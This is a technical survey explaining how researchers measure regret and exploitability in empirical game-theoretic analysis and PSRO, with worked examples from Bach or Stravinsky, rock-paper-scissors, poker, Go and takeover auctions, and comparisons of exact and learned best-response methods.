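# Judging whether multi-agent learners have reached equilibrium: regret in the true game, and Nash versus subgame-perfect meta-solvers

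## Regret, equilibrium and games built from simulation

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations, such as auctions, negotiations and card games, in which each participant's result also depends on what the others choose. Most such situations are too large to write down in full and solve, so researchers work from a simulator. They run many contests among a limited set of strategies, build a small game from the results and solve it. They then train new strategies against the solution, add them to the set and repeat. The general approach is called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

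The aim is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Solving the small game gives an equilibrium of that game, which may not be close to an equilibrium of the full game. Researchers check this by measuring its regret, which is how much a participant could gain in the full game by changing only its own strategy. This measurement can mislead, especially in games where participants take turns. How fast regret falls depends on which solution of the small game the new strategies are trained to beat.

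### Payoffs, best responses and regret

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) illustrates this with an old example, Bach or Stravinsky. Two people each choose one of two concerts without knowing the other's choice. Both want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

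| | Column plays Bach | Column plays Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Choosing one concert for certain is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as choosing the concert by tossing a coin. A strategy profile, usually written $\sigma$, assigns one strategy to each player, and $\sigma_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of everyone except player $i$. A player's payoff from a mixed profile is the average of their payoffs in the cells, weighted by each cell's probability. If both players toss a fair coin, each cell has probability one quarter and each player's expected payoff is $(3+0+0+2)/4 = 1.25$.

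A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most while the others' strategies stay fixed. Against a coin-tossing column player, Bach earns the row player 1.5 and Stravinsky earns 1, so Bach is the best response. The coin toss earns 1.25, which leaves the row player with a regret of 0.25. In general, with $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma) = \sum_i \mathrm{Reg}_i(\sigma).$$

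The maximum runs over every strategy open to player $i$, including the one it already plays, so regret is never negative. A profile's regret is the sum of its players' regrets. It is 0.5 when both players choose by coin toss. It is 4 when the row player goes to Bach and the column player to Stravinsky, since each could gain 2 by joining the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile with zero regret. This game has three: both players go to Bach, both go to Stravinsky, or the row player picks Bach with probability 3/5 and the column player picks it with probability 2/5. In the mixed equilibrium, each player expects 1.2 from either concert and so has no reason to change. That is slightly less than the 1.25 both would expect if each tossed a fair coin, which is not an equilibrium. A profile with zero regret is stable, but it can still be poor for everybody. Because a game may have several equilibria,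 a program that solves it also has to pick one.

Computed equilibria are rarely exact, so researchers settle for approximate ones. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone; the coin-tossing profile is a 0.25-Nash equilibrium. Papers differ in how they combine the players' regrets into one number. Wellman and colleagues take the largest. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2021) takes the sum, which much of the machine-learning literature calls NashConv. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) takes the average and calls it exploitability, a term others use for the sum. All three measures are zero at the same profiles, but in a two-player game the sum is twice the average, so comparing figures across papers requires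 checking which measure each one uses.

### Games played in sequence

A payoff table treats each strategy as a single choice. Many games unfold move by move, and the extensive form represents them as a tree. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2022), in *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a small example in which player 1 moves, a chance event follows, and player 2 then moves after seeing the chance event but not player 1's choice. Their version has ten actions at each move. With two actions each, and with probabilities invented for illustration, it looks like this:

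```
Player 1 -- left  -- chance -- A (0.8) -- Player 2: up or down
         |                 \-- B (0.2) -- Player 2: up or down
         |
         \- right -- chance -- A (0.3) -- Player 2: up or down
                           \-- B (0.7) -- Player 2: up or down
```

Player 2 moves at four positions in the tree but cannot tell all of them apart. When it sees A, it does not know whether player 1 went left or right. Those two positions form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot distinguish, and the two positions after B form another. Player 2 must therefore use the same action probabilities at every position in an information set. A strategy in a tree gives a probability for every action at each of the player's information sets, including those that play may never reach.

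The number of complete plans rises quickly as a game grows. In the ten-action version, the tree has 200 endings, but the equivalent payoff table has 1,000 cells because player 2 has 100 pure strategies (ten choices after A times ten after B). As games get longer, the table becomes exponentially larger than the tree. The work described below also assumes perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what it has seen or done.

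The probability of reaching a position is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, write it as

$$r(h,\sigma) = r_0(h)\prod_{j} r_j(h,\sigma_j),$$

where $h$ is the position, $r_0(h)$ is the contribution of chance, and $r_j(h,\sigma_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ makes the choices that lead there. Suppose player 1 goes left half the time and player 2 answers A with "up" nine times in ten. Play then ends at left, A, up with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. The reach probability of an information set is the sum over its positions, so player 2 sees A with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. A player's expected payoff is the sum over all endings of the payoff there times the probability of getting there.

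An ending with reach probability zero adds nothing to that sum. If player 1 always goes left, changing the payoffs on the right side of the tree doesn't affect either player's expected payoff. Because of such unreached positions, there is a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires equilibrium in every self-contained part of the tree.

### The empirical game

Wellman and colleagues observe that a full formal description of a game has proved feasible only for artificial games, such as those with boards, cards and dice, or for highly simplified models of real situations. It is easier to write a simulator, a program that takes a strategy for each player, plays the game out and returns the payoffs. A simulator can include details that would make a payoff table or game tree unmanageable. However, it cannot identify the equilibrium, because it only returns samples, usually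 noisy ones, for the strategies it is given.

An empirical game summarizes those samples in a table that a solver can use. The analyst picks a limited set of strategies for each player, simulates the combinations many times and records the average payoffs. Wellman and colleagues build one for three bidders in three successive auctions. Each bidder picks a fraction, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and always bids that fraction of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings so far. That makes 27 combinations, but only ten need simulating because the bidders are interchangeable, and the survey averages 10,000 runs of each. When the other two bid at 0.3, a bidder earns 51.5 by doing the same, 44.2 at 0.5 and 28.9 at 0.7. All three bidding at 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium of the table, and it is the only one in pure strategies.

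Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder at 0.4 against two at 0.3. It earned 50.48, so that deviation fails too. This doesn't establish that all three bidding at 0.3 is an equilibrium of the auction, because a bidder need not use a fixed fraction. It could bid lower still, or adjust its bids to the prices it saw in the earlier auctions, and the table has no entries for these strategies.

The true game, which many papers call the underlying game, is the full game that the simulator plays, with every strategy it allows. An empirical game omits parts of the true game and contains sampling error. It often also loses the sequence of moves, because it is usually a payoff table even when the simulator plays out hundreds of steps, though newer work builds it as a tree. The simulator may also misrepresent the market or negotiation it models, and calculating regret inside the simulator cannot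 reveal that.

### The PSRO loop

Early empirical games used strategies written by hand. The idea of generating strategies during the analysis has several sources. The most direct is the double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The method starts with a few strategies per player, finds an equilibrium of that restricted game, computes each player's best response to it from the full set of strategies, adds those responses to the game and repeats. When the best responses earn no more than the equilibrium strategies, the current equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

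In rock-paper-scissors, the method can start with rock alone. The best response is paper, and the equilibrium of the game with only rock and paper is for both players to play paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three strategies, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the process stops because no strategy does better against that mix. The process always ends in a finite game, but here it had to add every strategy first. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that in the worst case this can happen in games of any size.

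Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extends the idea to games where nobody can compute best responses or payoffs exactly. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, introduced it. "Policy" is the machine-learning word for a strategy, and an "oracle" is whatever procedure supplies the response. This version begins with one policy per player that acts at random. Each round, or epoch, then runs as follows.

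1. A solver takes the current empirical game and returns a profile, usually a mixture over the policies found so far.
2. For each player in turn, the program fixes the other players at that profile and trains a new policy against them by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. At the start of every practice game it draws the opponents' policies afresh from the mixture.
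3. The new policies join the players' strategy sets.
4. The simulator plays the combinations that have no payoff yet. In a two-player game with $k$ policies each, one new policy per player means $2k+1$ new cells.
5. The loop returns to step 1, unless it has used up its rounds or the estimated regret has dropped below a threshold.

Fixing the opponents in step 2 makes training tractable because it leaves an ordinary single-agent learning problem, to which any reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied. If several learners adapted at once, each one's environment would keep changing.

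### Two jobs for a solver

Lanctot and colleagues called the solver in step 1 the meta-strategy solver, or MSS, and let it be any rule that turns an empirical game into a profile. This was their main departure from double oracle, which always trains against a Nash equilibrium. A rule that weights all existing policies equally reproduces fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of past play. A rule that picks only the latest policy gives self-play. The MSS is used to choose the opponents that new strategies train against, so its profile doesn't have to be one that anyone would want to use.

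To judge how good the empirical game has become, researchers need a profile to score. The solver that picks it is the evaluation solver, called EVAL in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025). In much published work EVAL uses the same rule as the MSS, but it does not have to. A run may train against subgame-perfect equilibria and report the regret of a plain Nash equilibrium, or the reverse. Li and colleagues had AlphaEvolve, a language-model system, rewrite PSRO in search of better variants. They treated the two solvers as separate pieces of code, so the search could settle on different rules for training and scoring.

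If EVAL returns a Nash equilibrium, its regret within the empirical game is zero, up to the solver's accuracy, because a Nash equilibrium is defined by having zero regret. This holds in every epoch, including the first, when each player has only one policy. A four-strategy game that Wellman and colleagues take from earlier work by Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman illustrates the problem. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn their own number whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1 or itself, 6 against strategy 2 and 8 against strategy 3, so it is always the best choice, and the only equilibrium is for both players to use it.

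Suppose an analyst adds the strategies to the empirical game in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. The successive equilibria are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and each has zero regret in the empirical game that produced it. In the true game, a player at those profiles could gain 3, 4, 5 and 0 by deviating, so the profile regrets, summed over the two players, are 6, 8, 10 and 0. The solution gets worse until the final step. Double oracle would have done better here, since the best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4. An analyst with only the three-strategy table would see a stable solution and could not detect its true regret of 10. Evidence that the solution of an empirical game is near equilibrium in the true game has to come from strategies outside the table.

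## Measuring a solution's regret in the true game

To test a solution, researchers search for a better strategy for each player among all the strategies of the true game, including untrained ones. The calculation has five steps.

1. Take the profile that the evaluation solver returns from the current empirical game.
2. Turn each player's part of the profile into a strategy that can play the true game from start to finish.
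3. For each player, keep the others at the profile and find the best response among all the strategies that the true game allows.
4. Subtract what the player earns under the profile itself, which leaves that player's regret.
5. Add up the regrets of all the players.

Step 3 resembles PSRO's training step, except that it requires a true best response rather than the best one a learner found. Researchers usually repeat the calculation after every epoch and plot the results as a regret curve, as Konicki and colleagues did in their 2022 experiments.

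### An equilibrium with the highest regret

Wang and colleagues constructed a three-strategy game in which this test gives the opposite result from the empirical game. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so both players face the same choices.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Row plays 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| Row plays 3 | 2, −2 | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

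Suppose the empirical game contains only strategies 1 and 2. Strategy 2 earns one point more than strategy 1 whatever the opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both players to use strategy 2. The true game also contains strategy 3, which earns 2 against strategy 1 and 5 against strategy 2. That is more than either alternative earns, so strategy 3 is the best response to anything in the empirical game. The regrets follow by subtraction:

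- If both play 1, each earns 0 and could earn 2. The total is 2 + 2 = 4.
- If the row player plays 2 and the column player plays 1, the row player earns 1 and could earn 2, a gain of 1. The column player earns −1 and could earn 5, a gain of 6. The total is 7.
- If the row player plays 1 and the column player plays 2, the roles swap and the total is again 7.
- If both play 2, each earns 0 and could earn 5. The total is 10.

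Limiting deviations to strategies 1 and 2 gives the regrets inside the empirical game, and the two columns rank the profiles in opposite orders.

| Profile (row, column) | Regret in the empirical game | Regret in the true game |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 10 |

The equilibrium has the highest true-game regret of any profile in the empirical game, even when mixed strategies are included. If the row player uses strategy 2 with probability $p$ and the column player uses it with probability $q$, the regret is $4 + 3p + 3q$, which is largest at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1. Strategy 2 does slightly better than strategy 1 but loses far more heavily to strategy 3.

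This constructed game proves only that such a reversal can happen, but milder versions occur in practice. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, found that approximate equilibria of an empirical game tended to have lower regret in the full game than exact ones. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a similar effect in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They solved simplified versions of the game that group similar hands together. As their algorithm ran, the solution kept improving in the simplified game, but its regret in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, which they compare to overfitting in machine learning.

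A strategy set that supports a high-regret profile may also support one with lower regret. Here, the same two strategies allow a profile with a regret of 4, so the result depends on which profile the analyst scores.

### Playing a mixture of trained strategies

In PSRO, the profile to score is usually a mixture over the strategies trained so far, not the newest strategy alone. Their regrets can differ greatly, because each new strategy is a response to one particular mixture of opponents and may do badly against others. In the rock-paper-scissors run described earlier, the last strategy added is scissors. If a win is worth 1, scissors against scissors has a total regret of 2, since each player could gain 1 by switching to rock. The equal mixture of all three strategies has zero regret.

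A program plays such a mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each game and following it to the end, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. The opponent knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw, so a best response has to do well against the mixture as a whole. Finding a separate response to each policy and averaging the gains would overstate the regret. In rock-paper-scissors, it would give the equal mixture a regret of 2 instead of zero.

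The exact calculation needs a single strategy that gives a probability for every action at every information set, and averaging the policies' action probabilities produces the wrong strategy. Suppose a player first decides whether to stay in a game or leave, and later, if it stayed, whether to raise. Policy X always stays and then always raises, while policy Y stays 10% of the time and then never raises. With an equal mixture of the two, the player reaches the second decision using X in 50% of games and using Y in 5%. The mixture therefore raises there with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, whereas averaging the two policies' probabilities gives 50%.

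The sequence form, another way to write strategies, handles this automatically. For each sequence of a player's own moves, it records the product of the probabilities the player gives those moves. A mixture's sequence form is the weighted average of its members' sequence forms. Here that average is 0.55 for "stay" and 0.5 for "stay, then raise", and dividing the second by the first gives the 91% above.

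When the empirical game is itself a tree, the draw happens more often. In the 2025 version of tree-exploiting PSRO by Konicki and colleagues, an action in the tree is the label of a trained neural network. At each of their information sets in the empirical tree, the player draws a network from their strategy, and that network makes the player's moves in the simulator until play reaches the player's next information set in the tree. The networks receive everything the player has observed in the simulator, including details the tree omits.

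A neural network doesn't store its policy as a table of probabilities, so the analyst has to build one. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) feed every information set of the true game to the trained network, rule out illegal moves and record the resulting probabilities. They train the policies partly on games generated by a learned model, but calculate regret with the true rules and chance probabilities. If they used the learned model instead, its errors could hide profitable deviations.

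### Exact best responses in a game tree

To find an exact best response, a program first weights each position by the probability that chance and the other players lead there. It leaves out the responding player's own probabilities because the best response can choose any action. It then works backward from the end of the game, picking the best action at each information set.

In the small tree from earlier, player 2 sees the chance event, A or B, but not whether player 1 went left or right. Suppose player 1 again goes left half the time, and player 2 earns 3 for "up" after left, 4 for "down" after right, and nothing otherwise.

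| Player 2 sees | Weight of left | Weight of right | "Up" earns | "Down" earns | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 | Up |
| B | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 | Down |

Player 2's best response is "up" after A and "down" after B, which earns 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6. If player 2 actually plays "up" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, it earns 1.14 + 0.85 = 1.99, so its regret is 2.6 − 1.99 = 0.61.

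If the program picked the best action separately at each position in an information set, player 2 would in effect see player 1's move. Player 2 would earn 3 after every left and 4 after every right, or 3.5 on average, and its computed regret would be 1.51. Simultaneous moves raise the same issue. Holeček and Lisý represent them as consecutive moves and keep the first player's action out of the second player's information set.

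In longer games, where a player moves several times, the program works out the last decisions first and passes their values up the tree. At the player's own decisions it passes up the value of the best action. At chance events and opponents' moves it adds up the values of the branches, which already include the weights. The value at the root is the value of the best response. This works because the player has perfect recall, which means that all positions in an information set share the same history of the player's own choices, so those choices cannot change the relative weights of the positions.

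### The size of game that exact computation can handle

The basic method visits every position once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of positions, which multiplies with each extra move or possible chance outcome. Rudolph and colleagues timed *OpenSpiel* (2019), an open-source library of games and game-solving algorithms, on liar's dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on hidden dice. When each player had two three-sided dice, computing a best response took 10 seconds. With four-sided dice it took 527 seconds, and with five-sided dice the program ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

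Johanson and colleagues showed in 2011 that a careful method can make measuring regret much faster. Two-player limit hold'em has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ positions, and a program checking three billion a second would need ten years to visit them all. They instead searched the much smaller tree of public events, the bets and shared cards that both players see. At each point, a player may hold up to 1,326 pairs of private cards, and the program can use the same probabilities of the opponent's hands for all of them at once. They estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. A quicker way of comparing hands at the end of the game made that stage 7.7 times faster, and treating equivalent suits as identical made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The whole calculation took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

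These savings depend on features of poker. Rudolph and colleagues use the sequence form, which is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game trees in their tests. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' strategies in that form, player 1's expected payoff is $x^{\top} A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs weighted by chance. The product $Ay$ gives the weighted payoff for each sequence of player 1's moves, and one pass from the last moves to the first finds the best response. The program calculates the entries of $A$ as needed instead of storing them. The timings below come from a 24-core processor. In the dark and phantom games, the players cannot see each other's moves, and in the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

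| Game | Positions | Information sets | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| 3×3 dark hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt 3×3 dark hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

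Earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning mostly reported exact results for Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck and has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues regard such small games as a poor guide to large ones, because small games require very precise play in a few recurring situations, whereas large games require good play in situations the learner has never met.

In the larger games, across about 7,000 training runs, the original version of PSRO was largely uncompetitive with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a single network through self-play. In 3×3 dark hex it sometimes found an equilibrium, but with the same settings it failed on other random seeds. The experiment gave each method 10 million training steps and did not include later versions of PSRO, so the result applies only to this implementation at that training length.

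Exact calculation also requires a program that can list every position and every chance probability, which a simulator that only returns sampled payoffs cannot do. Exact regret is therefore available mainly in the benchmark games researchers use to compare methods, and seldom in the applications for which empirical games were developed. Current papers often calculate regret exactly in small games and estimate it in larger ones. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact results for two small poker games and trains an opponent to exploit the policy in larger ones. Holeček and Lisý also train an opponent for 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, and for 5×5 Battleship. A trained opponent may miss the best response, so these estimates are lower bounds on the true regret.

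### Reading the number

In the three-strategy game, when the row player plays 2 and the column player plays 1, the regrets are 1 and 6. Their sum, or NashConv, is 7, their average is 3.5 and their maximum is 6. A single paper may use more than one of these measures. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) report the sum, which they call exploitability, but use the largest individual regret to judge whether a profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The sum alone isn't enough to judge this, because a total of 10 could mean two regrets of 5 or one of 10. The sum also tends to grow with the number of players.

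Exploitability has a second meaning, as a property of one player's strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is how much more than the value of the game an opponent can win against that strategy, where the value is what a player earns at equilibrium. The players' own payoffs cancel out in the sum of regrets, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) + \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2').$$

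The first term depends only on player 2's strategy and the second only on player 1's. Subtracting the game's value from the first and adding it to the second gives the exploitabilities of the two strategies. These have the same total as the regrets but divide it differently between the players. In the example, the game's value is zero. The row player's strategy 2 can lose 5 to a best response and the column player's strategy 1 can lose 2, which again makes 7. The column player has the larger regret, even though its strategy is less exploitable, because it fails to exploit the row player's highly exploitable strategy. In games that are not zero-sum, such as bargaining, one player's loss need not be the other's gain, so only the regrets have a clear meaning.

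Regret is measured in the same units as payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies the regret by 100 without changing the game strategically, so a regret of 0.1 means little without the payoff scale. Wang and Wellman note that a regret threshold carries over from one game to another only if the payoff scales are comparable. Holeček and Lisý divide the rewards in Leduc poker by 13 so that they lie between −1 and 1, and a regret in those units has to be multiplied by 13 to compare it with one in chips. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports exploitability in poker endgames both in betting units and as a percentage of the pot. One of its two endgames starts with a pot 7.5 times larger than the other's, which raises the absolute figures.

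Simple strategies also provide a reference point. Johanson and colleagues measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. Always folding has an exploitability of 750, and always raising has 3,698. The least exploitable program they tested from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition scored 135, which means a perfect opponent could have won that much from it per game on average. By a common rule of thumb, a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

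A profile with small regret can be far from any equilibrium, and so can be a bad prediction of the outcome. Suppose a player has two actions, one that always gives a payoff of 1 and one that always gives 0.99. Always taking the second has a regret of only 0.01, yet at equilibrium the player never takes it. Now add a second player whose own choice affects no one's payoff, and who receives 100 if the first player takes the better action and nothing otherwise. The second player's regret is zero, so the profile's regret is still 0.01, but the second player receives 0 instead of the 100 it would get in equilibrium.

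A strategy close to an equilibrium can still have a large regret. If a player follows its equilibrium strategy except that one time in a hundred it plays an action that lowers its payoff by 1,000, its regret is 10.

Low regret is more reassuring in two-player zero-sum games. If the regrets add up to $\varepsilon$, neither strategy can do worse than the value of the game by more than $\varepsilon$ against any opponent. Actual opponents may come nowhere near this worst case. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that two agents with the same exploitability can differ in strength, and proposes also measuring how much training it takes to learn to exploit each one. In the 2010 poker competition, the program with an exploitability of 135 lost slightly, by 3 units per game, to one with an exploitability of 300. Another program with an exploitability of 399 won the event that rewarded total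 winnings against the whole field.

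## When the best response has to be learned

Most games of interest are too large for an exact calculation, so researchers look for a good deviation and accept the best one they find. They may search for strong replies during play, train a learner against the profile, or try out strategies left over from earlier training runs. Each of these substitutes gives a lower bound on regret. If $d$ is the deviation found for player $i$, then

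$$u_i(d,\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \;\le\; \max_{\sigma_i'} u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) = \mathrm{Reg}_i(\sigma),$$

because $d$ is only one of the strategies that the maximum covers. The difference between the two sides is called the slack.

A profitable deviation proves that the profile is not an equilibrium and that its regret is at least the gain from that deviation. If a search finds none, either no profitable deviation exists or the search was too weak to find one. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for such a profile, which means only that a search with the given resources did not refute it.

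### Searching for a deviation during play

An early method, local best response, came from poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016) introduced it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, where they tested programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a game with over $10^{160}$ decision points in which players may bet any amount. The method plays hands against the program without building a strategy in advance, and chooses each action in two steps.

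1. It updates the probability of each pair of private cards the opponent may hold. All possible pairs start out equally likely. After each action by the opponent, the method multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the opponent's strategy takes that action with those cards, then rescales the results to sum to one.
2. It computes the expected winnings from each bet, assuming that if the opponent doesn't fold at once, both players will check or call until the end. It then takes the best action.

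Suppose the pot is 100, the opponent folds to a bet of 100 with probability 0.4, and the method wins 45% of the hands in which the opponent calls. The bet is worth $0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 100) = 61$. The method's average winnings over many hands estimate exploitability. Because the method plays by the rules and never sees the opponent's cards, on average it cannot win more than a best response would.

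The method needs the opponent's full strategy, because it must know how the opponent would play every possible hand. When the method considers $n$ bet sizes, a hand takes up to $1{,}326n + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary play. In the experiments, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to half an hour when the method could only fold or call, and generally up to eight hours when it considered 56 bet sizes.

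Even this crude search showed that the programs were highly exploitable. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition and two older programs. With 97.5% confidence, each could lose more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand, over four times what a player loses by always folding. In the competition, fewer than 24 thousandths had separated the top three.

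Local best response can also win much less than a true best response. Against an opponent that always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are out, bets everything when it is ahead, and wins about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it won 49. Against one of the older programs, the same restriction raised its winnings from 619 to 5,062 thousandths of a big blind a hand. Having more options can reduce local best response's winnings because it chooses greedily, although it can never hurt a true best response.

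Against another program, which did not group similar hands together, local best response's result depended on which bets it could make. When it could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, which gave no evidence that the program was exploitable, although an exact best response limited to the same actions won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403, because the program had planned only for pot-sized and all-in bets.

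*Approximate exploitability*, from DeepMind, replaced the poker-specific assumptions with learning. Its exploiter samples the hidden cards in proportion to their probability given the opponent's strategy, simulates continuations, and uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves. The researchers compared it with local best response in no-limit hold'em with four actions, against simple opponents whose exact exploitability they could calculate.

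| Opponent | Share found by the learned exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response does well against the calling opponent because it assumes that everyone calls to the end, which is what this opponent does. Beating random play requires planning several moves ahead, which local best response does not do.

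The learned exploiter requires a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, while an exact best response took 30 microseconds. The chess and Go experiments ran for over a day, using 64 of Google's specialized processors to generate games and 4 to train the network. Because of these demands, the researchers did not tune the settings for chess and Go, although the number of simulations per move had made a very large difference in the small card games.

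In chess, the exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero trained on 50,000 batches of games but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. The researchers believe the exploiter never won a game by chance against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The final AlphaZero agent was not especially strong, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The exploiter's failure is weak evidence that this agent was hard to exploit.

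In Go the exploiter won almost every game, partly because of the scoring rules. It played on until the board was nearly full, and the agent then passed in a position that it wrongly evaluated as won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent, but the computer's rules did not. The regret was therefore real in the simulated game but a poor measure of the agent's skill at Go as people play it.

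### Training an exploiter

Many recent papers leave out the search and train an ordinary reinforcement learner against the fixed profile, much as PSRO does when it adds a strategy. They often use PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves a neural network in small steps. After training, the learner plays evaluation games, and its average payoff minus that of the original strategy is the estimated regret. The procedure runs once for each player, since each has a different best response.

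When a learned exploiter succeeds, the conclusion is firm. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every policy tested, including those trained with PSRO, and over 90% against policies trained by independent learners. Training the exploiter longer could not overturn the finding that these policies were far from equilibrium.

A decline in the exploiters' earnings is harder to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each seat at the table. The exploiters earned about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against much later versions. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the exploiters may also have found it harder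 to learn against a better opponent, as happened in chess. The exploiters' remaining profit still proves that even the later versions were exploitable.

Researchers can separate these explanations by testing the exploiter on profiles whose regret they know. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) did this for a takeover auction in which two bidders each receive a noisy signal of a company's value. The test profiles were mixtures of a near-equilibrium strategy and random play, so their exact exploitability, here the average of the two players' regrets, could range from almost 0 to almost 1. Naboulsi trained five exploiters for each mixture, using different random seeds. A second version gave each bidder three signals, which multiplied the number of information sets.

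| Signals per bidder | Exact exploitability | Learned estimate | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.903 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 0.001 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.942 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.157 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0% |

The exploiter found nearly all of the regret when it was large but little or none when it was small, so it was least reliable for profiles close to equilibrium, where researchers most need it. This is probably because a learner has trouble telling small gains from the luck of individual games. Naboulsi concludes that the estimate is reliable for regrets down to about 0.04 with one signal, but only down to about 0.10 with three. A claim that an exploiter finds "90% of the exact regret" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large that regret is.

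Naboulsi then applied the exploiter to an auction with eight signals per bidder and about $6 \times 10^{14}$ possible histories, too many for an exact calculation. The estimate was 0.999 for random bidding, 0.071 for a naive bidder that ignores the bad news implied by winning, and 0.000 for the trained policies. Doubling the exploiter's training and widening its network did not change the first two estimates.

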